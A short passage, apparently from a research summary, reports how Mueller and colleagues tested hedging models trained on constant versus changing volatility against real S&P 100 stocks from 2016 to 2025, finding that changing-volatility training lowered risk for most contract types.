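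Finally, Mueller and colleagues tested the two training methods on real stocks in the S&P 100 index from 2016 to 2025, using ten types of contract. They had estimated the range of volatilities from the previous ten years. For four common types, the two methods did about equally well, though training on constant volatility did slightly better. For the other six, training on changing volatility led to lower risk, often by a wide margin. Training on changing volatility also did best overall in the tenth of trading periods with the largest swings in volatility. Real volatility doesn't change by sudden random draws with a fixed probability, so training on one kind of change also helped with changes the simulator had not reproduced exactly.
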